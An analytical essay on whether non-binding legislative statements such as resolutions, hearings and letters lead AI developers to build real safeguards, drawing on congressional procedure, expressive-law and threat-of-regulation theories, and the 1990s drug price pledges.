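# Whether non-binding legislative statements change how AI developers build safeguards

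## Kinds of non-binding statement and how to tell whether one worked

A non-binding legislative statement is a resolution, hearing, letter, report or public appeal by legislators that creates no legal duty for the company it concerns. Legislatures have made many such statements about artificial intelligence in recent years. They often address frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators have pressed these companies to keep their promises about testing and to protect children who talk to chatbots, usually without a law requiring it.

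Whether a non-binding statement changes what companies build, or only what they say, is an empirical question. It is hard to answer because a company that receives a letter in March and adds a safety feature in May may have been planning the feature since January. Answering it requires being clear about what legislators can and cannot force a company to do, and agreeing in advance on what would count as success.

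### What legislators can say without commanding

The United States Congress has a well-documented set of forms, and one confusing word. Some resolutions are laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025) sets out the differences, which come down to who has to agree:

| Form | Who has to agree | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Both chambers, then the President | A law |
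| Joint resolution | Both chambers, then the President (except for constitutional amendments) | A law, or a proposed amendment |
| Concurrent resolution | Both chambers | A shared opinion, or a rule for Congress as a whole |
| Simple resolution | One chamber | That chamber's opinion, or a rule for itself |

Congress can declare war by joint resolution, but concurrent and simple resolutions never go to the President, so they make no law for anyone outside Congress. They can matter a great deal inside Congress, where a chamber uses a simple resolution to set up a select committee or cite a witness for contempt.

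When one or both chambers use these weaker forms to state an opinion, the result is called a "sense-of" resolution, as in "the sense of the Senate". Many of them concern foreign policy, according to an informal survey in the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2019). In the 2019-2020 Congress, the House majority leader refused to schedule resolutions that merely congratulated someone, but would schedule one that condemned something or called on others to act. A resolution urging AI developers to test their models would therefore have been eligible for scheduling.

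Congress can also put sense-of language inside a bill, and here a stranger can easily go wrong. The President signs the bill, the provision sits in the statute between real commands, and it still has no force of law. A developer who reads there that companies "should" contain dangerous models owes nobody anything. (Federal agencies do watch such provisions, as a hint of binding law to come.)

A hearing is a meeting at which a committee takes testimony. The committee cannot order a company to change its product at a hearing, and executives often appear by invitation. But the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) explains that, under the federal false-statements law, a witness who wilfully lies to a committee faces a fine of up to $250,000 or up to five years in prison, even if the witness is not under oath. The same law covers interviews with committee staff.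 Executives can therefore decline to promise anything, but they risk prosecution if they wilfully lie about their existing safeguards.

Letters are the easiest form to produce and, for AI, a very common one. A single senator, a group of thirty members or a committee chair can send one. None of these letters is enforceable without a subpoena, not even the chair's, as Rapallo (2026) states explicitly in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*. Companies regularly answer anyway. Rapallo cites a two-year House investigation of drug pricing in which the committee obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without issuing any subpoenas for them.

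According to Rapallo, the general view within Congress is that every member has authority to investigate. In an opinion about requests to the executive branch, the Department of Justice took the narrower position that only a chamber, or a committee or chair acting for it, can conduct oversight, and that other members are simply asking for information. The dispute makes little difference to a company, which may decline an individual member's request on either view.

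Some committee reports accompany a bill and set out how the committee expects agencies to spend money or apply the text. Aherne (2023) notes in *Appropriations Report Language* that this language does not bind as a statute does. The rest present the findings of an investigation and recommend what companies or agencies should do next. A joint public appeal is even less formal. Legislators, sometimes from several parliaments and sometimes alongside scientists or campaigners, sign and publish a common text. No chamber votes on it, and no one is obliged to reply.

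### Near neighbours

Letters are most often confused with subpoenas, which are formal demands for documents or testimony that the recipient has a legal duty to obey. Defying a subpoena can lead to a civil suit or to prosecution for contempt of Congress, which carries a fine and up to a year in prison. Such fights are rare. Rapallo counts 23 House or Senate floor votes for contempt between 1980 and 2022. Even so, the possibility of a subpoena gives some letters more weight than others. In the House, most committee chairs can issue one alone. In the Senate, by the Congressional Research Service's count, only one committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do so without the consent of the senior minority member. A company's lawyers may therefore worry more about a request from a House chair than about an identically worded one from a minority senator.

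Notice, though, what a subpoena is for. It compels information. No committee can subpoena a safeguard into existence; for that, legislators need a statute.

An introduced bill is technically non-binding too, since it obliges no one until both chambers pass it and the President signs it (or Congress overrides a veto), and it lapses if it hasn't passed by the time that Congress ends. Bills still belong in a separate category because they spell out a duty and start a process that could impose it. A company that reacts to a bill is reacting to a legislative threat, the perceived chance that binding law will follow if firms do not act by themselves. But a senator who writes a letter often has a bill pending on the same subject, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of the letter from that of the bill.

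In a voluntary commitment, such as those AI companies made to the White House in 2023, a company makes a public promise to a government and faces no penalty for breaking it. The promise is not a legislative statement, because it comes from the company, but a later letter from legislators complaining that the company broke it would be one.

Letters from attorneys general look the most like legislators' letters but differ the most in substance, because a state attorney general can sue. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general told AI companies to put guardrails in place against sexualising children. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI*, published by the Tennessee Attorney General's Office, quotes their warning: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* listed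 thirteen recipients, from Google and Meta to small makers of companion apps, and reported the signatories' view that the companies already had a legal obligation to children as consumers. A company that changes its chatbot after such a letter may be responding to the prospect of a lawsuit under existing law, so the change is weak evidence of what legislators' statements can do.

*Soft Law* (Gersen and Posner, 2008) defines soft law as rules from lawmaking bodies that lack the formalities needed for legal status but still influence how others behave, chiefly by revealing what Congress may do later. Its leading example, the congressional resolution, fits this definition well, but other forms do not. A letter from two senators does not come from a lawmaking body, and a sense-of provision inside a statute has been through every formality but still commands nothing. The definition is also hard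 to use for judging whether statements work, because it requires influence. A resolution that everybody ignored would not count as soft law, so a study of soft law could never record a failure. The broader category of non-binding legislative statements includes the ignored ones.

### How far did the company go?

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk of harm from an AI system. Examples include testing a new model on machines with no internet connection, requiring a separate group to approve test results before the product team can release a model, and checking chatbot users' ages to keep under-18s out of romantic role-play. A blog post about the importance of child safety is not a safeguard, and a published safety policy becomes one only when somebody at the company has to act differently because of it.

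Responses to a legislative statement then fall on a scale of five steps.

1. **No response.** The company does not answer, and outsiders can see no change.
2. **Words or information only.** It sends a reply, a witness or a stack of documents, and its systems stay as they were.
3. **Announced change.** It names a specific measure that it will build or says it has built, but nobody outside can yet find the measure in operation.
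4. **Implemented safeguard.** The measure is running, and users, testers or documents show as much.
5. **Lasting safeguard, checked from outside.** The measure is still there after roughly a year, and someone whom the company does not control has examined whether it works.

A case belongs at the highest step that public evidence supports. The scale measures safeguards rather than compliance, so if a committee asks only for documents and the company provides them all, the company is still at the second step. The one-year minimum for the top step is somewhat arbitrary, and it means that a change made in the autumn of 2026 cannot have reached that step yet, however good it is.

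### Did the statement cause it?

A company can reach the top of the scale for reasons unrelated to legislators. Five checks help tell whether a statement influenced the company, though they do not produce a score.

- *Did the change come after the statement?* The date that matters is the day the company learned what legislators wanted. For a hearing this can be weeks before the cameras arrive, since committees invite witnesses in advance.
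- *Does the change match what legislators asked for?* A match on some odd detail is worth much more than a match on a thing every critic was already demanding.
- *Does a confounder explain the change as well?* A confounder is another event, such as a lawsuit, an accident or a press report, that could have produced the same result. Expect to find one. Legislators tend to write when a subject is already in the news, and the company reads the news too.
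- *How does the company explain it?* Usually this is weak evidence. It gets stronger when the explanation is embarrassing, or when it comes from an internal document that nobody wrote for publication.
- *Did firms that legislators had not addressed make the same change?* If they did, a shared cause such as customer demand becomes more likely. But the other firms may also have read the letter and decided not to wait for their own, in which case the statement worked more widely than it seemed to. When legislators address a whole industry at once, there may be no such firms to compare.

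Larkspur, an invented company, sells a voice-cloning tool. On March 3, three senators write to Larkspur about scam calls. They ask it to require a recording in which the person whose voice is to be cloned gives consent and says the date, and to let an outside auditor test the system. On April 20, Larkspur starts requiring the dated recording but does not hire an auditor. Customers find that the tool will not work without the recording.

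That is an implemented safeguard. It followed the statement, and seven weeks is long enough to build a consent screen, but a test version from February already had one that did not ask for the date. The match is also partial because there is no audit. Still, a spoken date is an unusual thing to request, so Larkspur's use of one suggests the statement had some influence.

One confounder is a lawsuit filed against Larkspur on March 15 by a man who had lost his savings to a cloned voice. The lawsuit explains Larkspur's hurry well, but the man's lawyers wanted money and never mentioned dates. Larkspur's announcement thanks "users and policymakers" and omits the lawsuit, as a company defending a case would do whatever its real reasons were. Of two rivals that received no letter, one added an undated consent recording in June and the other did nothing.

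My invented senators probably account for the spoken date, though they would claim credit for the whole safeguard. Larkspur would probably have added some kind of consent step anyway, as both the February version and the rival suggest. If Larkspur had shipped the undated version, there would be little reason to credit the senators with anything.

### Why the public record leans

The evidence on real cases is worse than Larkspur's, and it is biased because companies choose what to disclose. A company publishes a launch post for a new parental control but says nothing when it switches off a monitoring system six months later. This makes cases appear closer to the third and fourth steps than they are and hides the ones that slid back. The Supreme Court made a similar observation about Congress's sources in 1927, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, writing that information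 people volunteer "is not always accurate or complete".

A legislator who wrote to a company has good reason to announce that the company gave way, and little reason to announce that it never replied. The company may also say publicly that the letter worked, because it wants to look responsive. Their agreement therefore shouldn't be counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

The public record can also understate the influence of these statements. Much of what committees do happens in calls and briefings between staff, which the Congressional Research Service describes as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. A company might fix something after such a call and never say why. It might also deny that a letter influenced it, to avoid getting more letters or helping someone who is suing it. Outsiders can't tell how much influence is hidden in these ways.

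A company's statements to a legislative committee deserve more trust than its statements to customers, because wilfully lying to the committee is a crime. An outside test of the product is better evidence than either. A press release from a company or a senator shows when they wanted credit, but it is weak evidence that safeguards changed.

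## Why a statement without penalties might change conduct

A company that ignores a senator's letter breaks no law and pays no fine. If it changes its conduct anyway, it must be because of what it learned from the letter, what it now expects its rivals to do, how its own staff see the matter, or what it fears Congress will do next. Legal scholars and economists have studied these reasons since the 1990s, mostly in relation to pollution, voting and cleaning up after dogs. The differences matter for AI because each reason would lead a frontier developer to build different safeguards and keep them for different lengths of time.

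### What legislators reveal

Gersen and Posner, both law professors, treat a congressional resolution as a signal of what Congress may do next. A majority that votes for a resolution on testing AI models shows that it cares about the subject and roughly what it wants. Companies then conclude that a binding law on testing is more likely, and some of them start to adapt before anyone has drafted one, although the resolution doesn't bind them.

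A vote also shows what legislators believe, which is useful to a firm that knows less than they do about the subject. Frontier developers usually know more than Congress about what their own models can do, so they would learn little from a resolution warning of dangerous hacking abilities. They may know much less about what happens to teenagers who spend every evening with a chatbot, which legislators hear about from parents.

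A legislative statement is more informative to companies when it was harder to produce. A letter from one minority senator takes a few hours of staff time. A resolution that the Senate passes by unanimous consent might show only that nobody minded enough to object. Companies learn more when a committee chair spends three days on hearings, or when members who rarely agree sign the same text.

Richard McAdams, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has a theory of how law works without punishment. *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, his law school's report on one of his talks, divides the theory into two parts: law helps people coordinate, and it gives them new information. That information can be about risk, as in an example from the economist Funk (2004) in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*: a smoking ban may lead people to conclude that smoke is more dangerous than they had thought.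 It can also be about public approval, because legislators want votes, so when they condemn a practice, onlookers reasonably infer that voters dislike it.

A developer reacting to news about public approval would choose safeguards that the public can see. For example, it would add parental controls before it improved the monitoring of models on its internal network, which customers do not see. A developer reacting to a signal of future law would build whatever safeguards it expected the law to require, whether or not the public could see them.

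### Picking one answer among several

Suppose drivers arrive in a new country that has no settled side of the road, and an official announces "keep right". Each driver keeps right because she expects the others to, and she would do so even if she despised the official and there were no police. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* uses a similar example to show that the effect depends on neither sanctions nor respect for the law. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams calls the announced rule a focal point, meaning a solution that stands out among several, so that everyone expects everyone else to choose it.

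Pure cases like this are rare, because people usually care which solution is chosen. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, therefore used Hawk/Dove, also called Chicken, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each decide whether to press on or give way, like drivers meeting at a junction with no sign. Each would most like to press on while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. The game has two stable outcomes, one with each player yielding, and the players disagree about which is better. The experimenters added an outside message that pointed to one of these outcomes and carried no reward or penalty.

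Players tended to reach the outcome in the message, even though it left one of them worse off than the alternative would have. This happened even when they could see that the message was picked at random. A message from a person worked better than a random one only if that person had earned the role by merit. So a senator might not need expertise in AI to move an industry from one practice to another, provided that everyone in the industry has heard the senator and wants to avoid a clash.

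Guzman and Meyer made a similar argument about governments in *International Soft Law* (2010). Where states mainly want to match one another, a non-binding text is enough, because no state gains by departing from it. They also suggested that states have a reason to choose soft law when nobody is sure which rule will still look sensible in a few years, because soft law is easier to change. That reason applies to AI at least as well as to treaties.

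Developers would benefit from agreeing on some standards, such as a format for warning each other about attacks on their models and an age below which chatbots refuse romantic role-play. Several formats and ages would work, so if a committee named one of each, firms might well adopt them without further pressure.

A focal point cannot help when the safeguard is a three-month launch delay for testing, because firms have no shared wish to match each other. Each developer would like its rivals to wait while it ships, and it gains most from shipping when it expects all of them to wait. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 paper on the strains in AI governance, describes this pressure among frontier developers, arguing that when one lab weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow.

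Eric Posner, who wrote *Soft Law* with Gersen, is only partly persuaded by game-theoretic models of norms. In *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, a review of McAdams's later book, he complains that such models seemed able "to explain too much". They can show that cooperation is consistent with rational choice, but are less good at showing that it had to happen. After the fact, almost any common practice can look like a focal point. To credit legislators with creating one, an outsider would want to know that firms had several workable options before the statement and then settled on the one legislators had named.

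### Duties and norms

The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Robert Cooter argued that law can change what people think they owe each other. Funk, following McAdams, defines a social norm as an informal regularity that people feel obliged to follow out of inner duty, fear of other people's disapproval, or both. When a legislature declares something a duty, it strengthens the norm in favor of it. People who already believed in the duty feel freer to scold those who break it, and those who break it start to feel uneasy.

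Cooter's best-known example is Berkeley, California, which passed a law requiring owners to clean up after their dogs. The city hardly enforced it, yet many owners apparently complied. Something similar could happen at an AI company. An engineer who objects to skipping a test can usually cite little besides her own judgement. If the Senate had condemned companies that skip such tests, she could cite that too, and a manager might find it more awkward to overrule her. A safeguard adopted this way could outlast Congress's interest in it, because the engineer would still be at the company.

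Funk found the evidence from Berkeley's dog-waste law weak because nobody had measured how much waste there was beforehand or compared Berkeley with a city, such as San Francisco, that had not passed such a law. She looked for a law with a minimal penalty and a proper comparison group, and found one in Switzerland.

In 1951, five of the 26 Swiss cantons fined citizens who did not vote, in most cases one franc, or less than a dollar. Four of the five later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine, at different times. Funk compared turnout in these cantons with turnout in the others in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, controlling for lasting differences between cantons, nationwide trends, age, education and unemployment. Abolishing the duty lowered turnout by six to ten percentage points on average. A one-franc fine seems too small to explain that drop. Postal voting,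 which saved people a trip to the polls, changed the practical incentive to vote much more than the fine did, yet it did not measurably raise turnout.

But Funk studied only four law changes, and their results varied widely. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 percentage points in Aargau and hardly at all in Zurich. In St. Gallen, it had dropped sharply before the law changed. When Funk let each canton follow its own trend, only Aargau still showed a large effect, although the trends left very little variation for the law to explain. Aargau also had higher turnout when the duty to vote ended, at about 80%, compared with 40 to 50% in the other cantons.

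If that pattern carries over, legislators will have the most influence over practices that most developers already follow, such as doing some testing before release, and the least over practices that hardly any follow. The parallel is loose, though, because Funk measured the effect of removing a legal duty, whereas a resolution never creates one. The Swiss authorities also sent non-voters a bill or added the fine to their taxes. Funk allows that these reminders of the duty may have sustained the norm, and Congress would have to keep sending developers letters to get the same effect.

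*Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) isolated the effect of a stated duty in a laboratory experiment in Siena. The experimenters put 108 students into groups of six and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or place in a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.3 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.8 tokens in total while the giver got back only 0.3. The experimenters then announced a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session.

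The experimenters backed the minimum with a deliberately weak incentive. Each student had a one-in-twelve chance of being checked, and those checked were charged 1.2 tokens for each token they gave below the minimum or paid 1.2 for each token above it. On average, this added 0.1 to the return on every token given, whatever the minimum was. A student who cared only about money would therefore still lose 0.6 on each token given, and would give nothing in any of the three versions.

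The announced minimum still clearly affected giving. This was partly because many people cooperate if they think others will, and the minimum changed what students expected others to do. The researchers also asked each student how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Those answers differed between the versions too, so the stated duty seems to have changed students' willingness to give as well as their expectations of others.

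The effect of a stated obligation fades over time. Galbiati and Vertova (2006), in *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, found that in repeated games a stated minimum could slow the decline in contributions but could not stop it. When they unexpectedly raised the minimum, contributions recovered for a while. *Asymmetric obligations*, another repeated experiment with very weak incentives, also found a strong initial effect that faded. In later experiments, however, Vertova (2014), in *How laws affect behavior*, reports that requests together with small incentives strongly sustained cooperation. It isn't obvious why a small incentive was enough there and not in the earlier games. For AI, a cautious reading is that a developer responding only to a stated duty will do the most in the first few months and may need to be reminded.

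Who made the rule also seems to matter. The economists Tyran and Feld found that people obeyed a rule with mild sanctions if they had accepted it in a vote, because the vote led them to expect others to cooperate. Severe sanctions deterred free riding almost perfectly even without a vote. AI executives do not vote in Congress, but they sometimes publicly agree with a request when they testify. The closest equivalent to Tyran and Feld's vote would be several rival executives endorsing the same request at one hearing.

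The psychologists Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage in 2015. After the ruling, people perceived greater public support for same-sex marriage, but their own opinions had not detectably changed. An official pronouncement may change what people think others believe long before it changes their own views, if it ever does. An AI company's staff could conclude from a hearing that the public has turned against a product they still like.

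### Paying to keep a law away

Economists usually argue, more bluntly, that firms behave well so that legislators will leave them alone. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) analyses a polluter that negotiates with a regulator under the threat of legislation. In its model, when there is only one firm, some voluntary agreement always leaves both sides better off. How much the firm cleans up depends on how likely legislation would be if the talks failed. If that probability is high enough, the firm may clean up as much as is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

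A simplified version fits on one line. Let *c* be the cost of a safeguard and *L* the cost to the firm of a binding law. Let *p0* be the chance of that law if the firm does nothing, and *p1* the chance if it adopts the safeguard. Doing nothing costs *p0 × L* on average. Acting costs *c* for certain, plus *p1 × L* because the law may come anyway. So the firm adopts the safeguard if

*c < (p0 − p1) × L*

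Suppose a law would cost a developer $100 million, and that adopting a safeguard would cut the chance of the law from 0.3 to 0.1. The developer should then be willing to spend up to $20 million. Other values give very different answers:

| Situation | *p0* | *p1* | Most the firm would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard would satisfy many legislators | 0.30 | 0.10 | $20 million |
| Hardly anyone expects a law | 0.02 | 0.00 | $2 million |
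| The law is coming whatever the firm does | 0.90 | 0.90 | Nothing |
| The firm is one of five that must act together | 0.30 | 0.26 | $4 million |

A letter from senators affects this calculation by changing the probabilities. If it makes a law look more likely, *p0* rises. If it explains what would satisfy the senators, *p1* falls, because the firm now knows what to build. Suppose *p1* stays at 0.1 while the letter raises *p0* from 0.15 to 0.3. The most the firm would spend to avoid a law then rises from $5 million to $20 million. The letter would therefore lead the firm to build a safeguard costing $12 million. The firm would have built one costing $3 million anyway, and would not build one costing $30 million even after the letter.

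The row with a *p0* of 0.02 describes a developer that is almost sure Congress will not act. No resolution, however alarming its language, can make avoiding a law worth more than $2 million to that developer. The president's position also matters, since a president can veto bills. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that Executive Order 14179, of January 2025, revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements and so reduced the outside constraint on labs. State legislatures can keep *p0* above zero when federal interest in regulation has faded.

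If a law is almost certain, a firm cannot prevent it by making a show of good behaviour, but it may still prepare early if waiting would be expensive. For example, a monitoring system might cost $10 million to build now and $15 million to build in a rush after the law passes. With a 90% chance of the law, waiting costs $13.5 million on average, so the firm should start now. With a 30% chance, waiting costs only $4.5 million on average. A company preparing for a law has reason to build what the bill describes, while one trying to prevent a law will look for the cheapest measure that satisfies legislators. Outsiders can sometimes tell which a company is doing by comparing its safeguards with the bill.

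#### Several firms, one law

The table's last row is the most important for AI, because a federal law would normally cover every frontier developer, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Suppose five similar firms each face a law that would cost them $100 million. If each adopts a $10 million safeguard, the chance of the law falls from 0.3 to 0.1, which lowers each firm's expected cost from the law by $20 million, so all five should adopt it. But if each firm accounts for a fifth of the fall, its own decision saves it only $4 million. Each would rather let the other four pay for safeguards, so none adopts one. Segerson and Miceli found that free riding can also make a voluntary agreement among polluters less likely.

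Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that when a threat targets a whole industry, some firms may still act while the rest free ride. In the five-developer example, this could happen if legislators would back off once three adopted the safeguard, but not before. Once three have adopted it, none of them gains by quitting, because quitting would save $10 million but bring back $20 million of expected cost. The other two have no reason to join. All five doing nothing is also stable, since one firm acting alone would not remove the threat.

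Legislators may do better by writing to one company by name than by appealing to "the industry", because the named company knows that its own answer will decide whether they are satisfied. This is an inference, though, and a company that thinks it is being singled out unfairly may be just as likely to resist.

Developers also share a risk that exists regardless of what Congress does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, points out that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, much as the accident at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. It argues that self-interested firms will still take too little care, because most of the damage from an accident would fall on their competitors. Developers could try to agree on a common standard, but they would have to trust each other and stay within antitrust law. A request from legislators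 might give them an occasion to talk, but it would not create that trust or change antitrust law.

Some firms may even want the binding law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and a second firm that adapts it for a particular use. In some versions of the game, binding safety minimums make both firms richer and the product safer, because neither would invest as much without a guarantee about what the other would do. For such firms *L* is negative, so the threat of regulation would not explain their good behaviour.

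#### The public has costs too

These examples take the chance of a law as given. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that it depends on whether consumers organise to get one. Organising is expensive, and firms can discourage it by regulating themselves.

Suppose a strict AI law would be worth $50 million to the public, and a campaign for it would cost $30 million and always succeed. The public would campaign and end up $20 million better off. If developers voluntarily provided protection worth $25 million, however, the law would add only another $25 million. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the public would not campaign. It would end up $5 million better off than with the law, and the developers would avoid the law.

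A hearing matters in this account because it makes campaigning cheaper. Committee staff gather the evidence, and television broadcasts it for free. If the cost of a campaign falls from $30 million to $10 million, developers have to provide protection worth more than $40 million to keep the public from campaigning. A hearing can have this effect even if legislators don't intend to pass anything.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that releases of toxic chemicals fell more under a stronger threat of regulation. Drug makers in the 1990s seem to have held down prices while Congress debated health reform. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a review of this literature, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation. If they are right, a developer will give much less weight to a letter if its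 signatories could not pass a bill.

### Whether companies can have norms

Evidence from Swiss voters and Italian students may not apply to OpenAI. A student who ignores a stated minimum may feel a little ashamed, but a company can't feel shame, and its managers answer to investors for sums far larger than the 14 euros that the average student took home in Siena. On this view, the threat model fits companies, and applying the experiments on duty to a frontier developer is a category mistake because they describe people.

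Scholars disagree about whether law without force changes even individuals' conduct. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts that law makes much difference without coercion. Rasmusen, an economist who reviewed Schauer's book together with McAdams's, concludes that coercion dominates, either directly or by supporting the norms that people absorb, though a considerable part of law also serves to coordinate and inform. The argument from coordination applies best to companies, because a firm can coordinate without a conscience if it wants to avoid a clash and can guess what its rivals will do.

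Norms may influence companies because companies consist of people and depend on others. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, who can leave. A hospital choosing a chatbot does not want to defend to its board a product criticized in a Senate hearing. Investors may see the same hearing as a warning about lawsuits. Losing staff, customers or investment would give a company a financial reason to change its conduct, even if it did not believe it had done wrong.

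Norms can be added to the threat model as an extra term. If *B* is what the company gains from its staff, customers and investors by adopting the safeguard, it adopts when *c < (p0 − p1) × L + B*. The developer in the earlier example expects no law and would spend only $2 million to avoid one. If three senior researchers would quit over the practice that senators have criticised, and replacing each would cost $5 million, that developer should be willing to spend $17 million, even though Congress is no more likely to pass a law.

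The reply is sound, but legislators deserve credit only for the part of *B* that they created. A letter did not prompt researchers who were already threatening to leave. Some safeguards are also profitable in themselves. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* lists possible reasons for a surge in voluntary environmental action by companies, including that pollution may be a symptom of waste, so cleaning up saves money. Similarly, a developer that stops its coding agent from deleting customers' files has made a better product, and would presumably have done so without any action by the Senate.

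Groups can also lead their members to reject a legislative statement. Nadler (2017) argues that law influences people more by shaping the values of their groups than by shaping their attitudes individually. An AI company is a close-knit group with strong opinions. Its staff may take a resolution to heart if they think legislators understand the technology, but they may become prouder of ignoring it if they see a legislator make a basic mistake, such as confusing two products.

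Frontier developers' conduct so far fits several of these explanations. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, they have invested more in safety than any law required, building evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they revise their commitments unilaterally and competition weakens those commitments. Managers who cared only about complying with existing law would not have built any of these safeguards. Managers who feared future law or wanted to keep their researchers might have. The most telling safeguards would be those that a company kept after the threat of law had gone and that customers could not see, because they would point to norms inside the company. Outsiders have the least evidence about these safeguards.

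### When the words replace the law

In the threat model, a firm pays for safeguards to reduce the chance of binding law. The developer spent up to $20 million on its safeguard because it cut that chance from 0.3 to 0.1. The letter could therefore succeed in changing the developer's conduct while also helping to prevent the bill from passing.

Whether the public gains depends on how good the safeguard is. If the law's protection is scored at 100, a 30% chance of the law gives the public an expected score of 30 without a safeguard. With a voluntary safeguard worth *s*, the public has a 90% chance of getting *s* and a 10% chance of getting the full 100. The public therefore gains if *s* is more than about 22, or a little over a fifth of the protection the law would have provided. That is a modest requirement, but a blog post about responsibility doesn't meet it, and such a post might still be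 enough to satisfy a busy committee.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned of voluntary environmental programmes run by companies. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. This is a problem for anyone who hopes legislators can persuade all frontier developers to join a common pledge, because the broad participation that best overcomes free riding is also most likely to reduce pressure for stricter regulation.

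Weak demands may do harm in another way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* presents a model in which a low safety minimum for the firm that adapts an AI model can lead the original developer to invest less. The finished product then just meets the minimum and is less safe than it would have been with no rule. That result concerns binding rules. A resolution sets no minimum, so it could have a similar effect only if customers or investors began to accept "we do what the Senate asked" as good enough.

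Statements can also make a law more likely. Hearings produce evidence and a written record, and staff learn enough from them to draft a bill. A voluntary safeguard may also help by showing that it can be done. Once one developer tests its models in isolation, legislators can ask why the others don't, and can more easily write the practice into law. In the terms of the model, *p1* is then higher than *p0*. A developer that dislikes regulation would have a reason to hold the safeguard back or build it quietly, while one that had already paid for it might welcome a law that forced its rivals to do the same.

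Delaying a law does the most damage when the safeguard does not last. When a bill dies at the end of a Congress and the committee gets a new chair, a law becomes less likely whether or not the company keeps its promise. If the company acted only because it feared the bill, it no longer has a reason to keep the safeguard. A statute would have stayed in force until legislators repealed it, but a company can remove a voluntary safeguard with a software update, unless legislators are still paying attention or someone inside the company has come to think the safeguard matters.

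## Drug prices in the 1990s and other measurements of firms under political pressure

In 1993, American drug companies had good reason to think that Congress would soon limit their prices. Congress never did, so the episode comes close to a natural test of the threat model. It is also better documented than most such episodes because drug makers publish their list prices. In *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, the economists Ellison and Wolfram (2006) used those records to see whether the companies with the most to lose from price regulation did the most to prevent it.

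In 1990, as complaints about drug prices grew, Merck became the first major drug company to promise to keep its price increases at or below inflation. A year later it publicly criticized its competitors for their large increases, but no other major company joined it. Harris Wofford won a Senate seat in 1991 on a platform of health reform, Bill Clinton won the presidency, and in January 1993 Hillary Clinton took charge of a task force to write a reform plan. Leaks that spring suggested that the task force wanted price controls. Over the year officials drafted the plan, drug companies' shares fell by more than 40% relative to the market.

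By March 1993, nine companies, including Merck, had made the same pledge, and twelve more followed during the year. The plan the president presented in September relied on Medicare's bargaining power instead of price controls. Its prospects peaked in October, and Congress shelved it in September 1994.

### Which companies had the most to lose

Ellison and Wolfram ranked 23 companies by two measures. The first was the average time left on a company's patents, weighted by sales. A company with ten years left on its patents can charge high prices for longer than one whose patents are about to expire, so it should be more willing to give up some profit now to keep regulators away. The second was the share of a company's sales that came from drugs used mainly by the elderly, since Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, gave the government a ready way to control the prices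 of those drugs.

The two rankings were almost unrelated. These five companies all joined the pledge:

| Company | Patent life left in 1993 | Sales from drugs mainly for the elderly | List-price growth per year, 1990–92 | List-price growth per year, 1993–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | 7.1 years | 58% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Pfizer | 6.4 years | 61% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Warner-Lambert | 1.8 years | 66% | 12.5% | 4.7% |
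| Upjohn | 0.8 years | 34% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 11.2 years | 0% | 7.8% | 3.3% |

All five companies slowed their price increases, including Upjohn, whose patents had nearly run out, and Johnson & Johnson, which had no major drugs in the elderly categories. A successful industry pledge would produce this slowdown, but so would a general change in the market.

The differences between companies are more informative. Those with long-lived patents increased their political donations the most. The correlation was 0.80, but Amgen, which had 20 years of patent life and raised its donations almost fivefold, probably accounts for a good part of it. When Ellison and Wolfram sorted companies into those above and below the median, the correlation fell to 0.39. Companies that sold a lot to the elderly were more likely to join the pledge. The five companies with no recorded pledge earned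 between 0 and 21% of their revenue from drugs for the elderly, against an average of 36% for all 23. Donating and pledging may have been substitutes, so tracking only one would have missed some of the worried companies.

### How the industry arrived at 4.2%

A pledge on prices invites free riding. In March 1993, the industry's trade association tried to address this by asking the Department of Justice for an antitrust exemption so that it could run a joint programme holding members' price increases to inflation. Officials asked why companies that had already pledged needed an exemption. The association replied that a joint programme could require independent audits and deal with members who exceeded the limit. The department refused the request on October 1.

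The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. Ellison and Wolfram had list prices for 663 versions of best-selling drugs, each a single strength, form and package size. Between April and October 1993, while the department was considering the request, companies changed 162 of those prices, raising 82 of them by almost exactly 4.2%. In earlier periods, no more than one or two price changes were that size.

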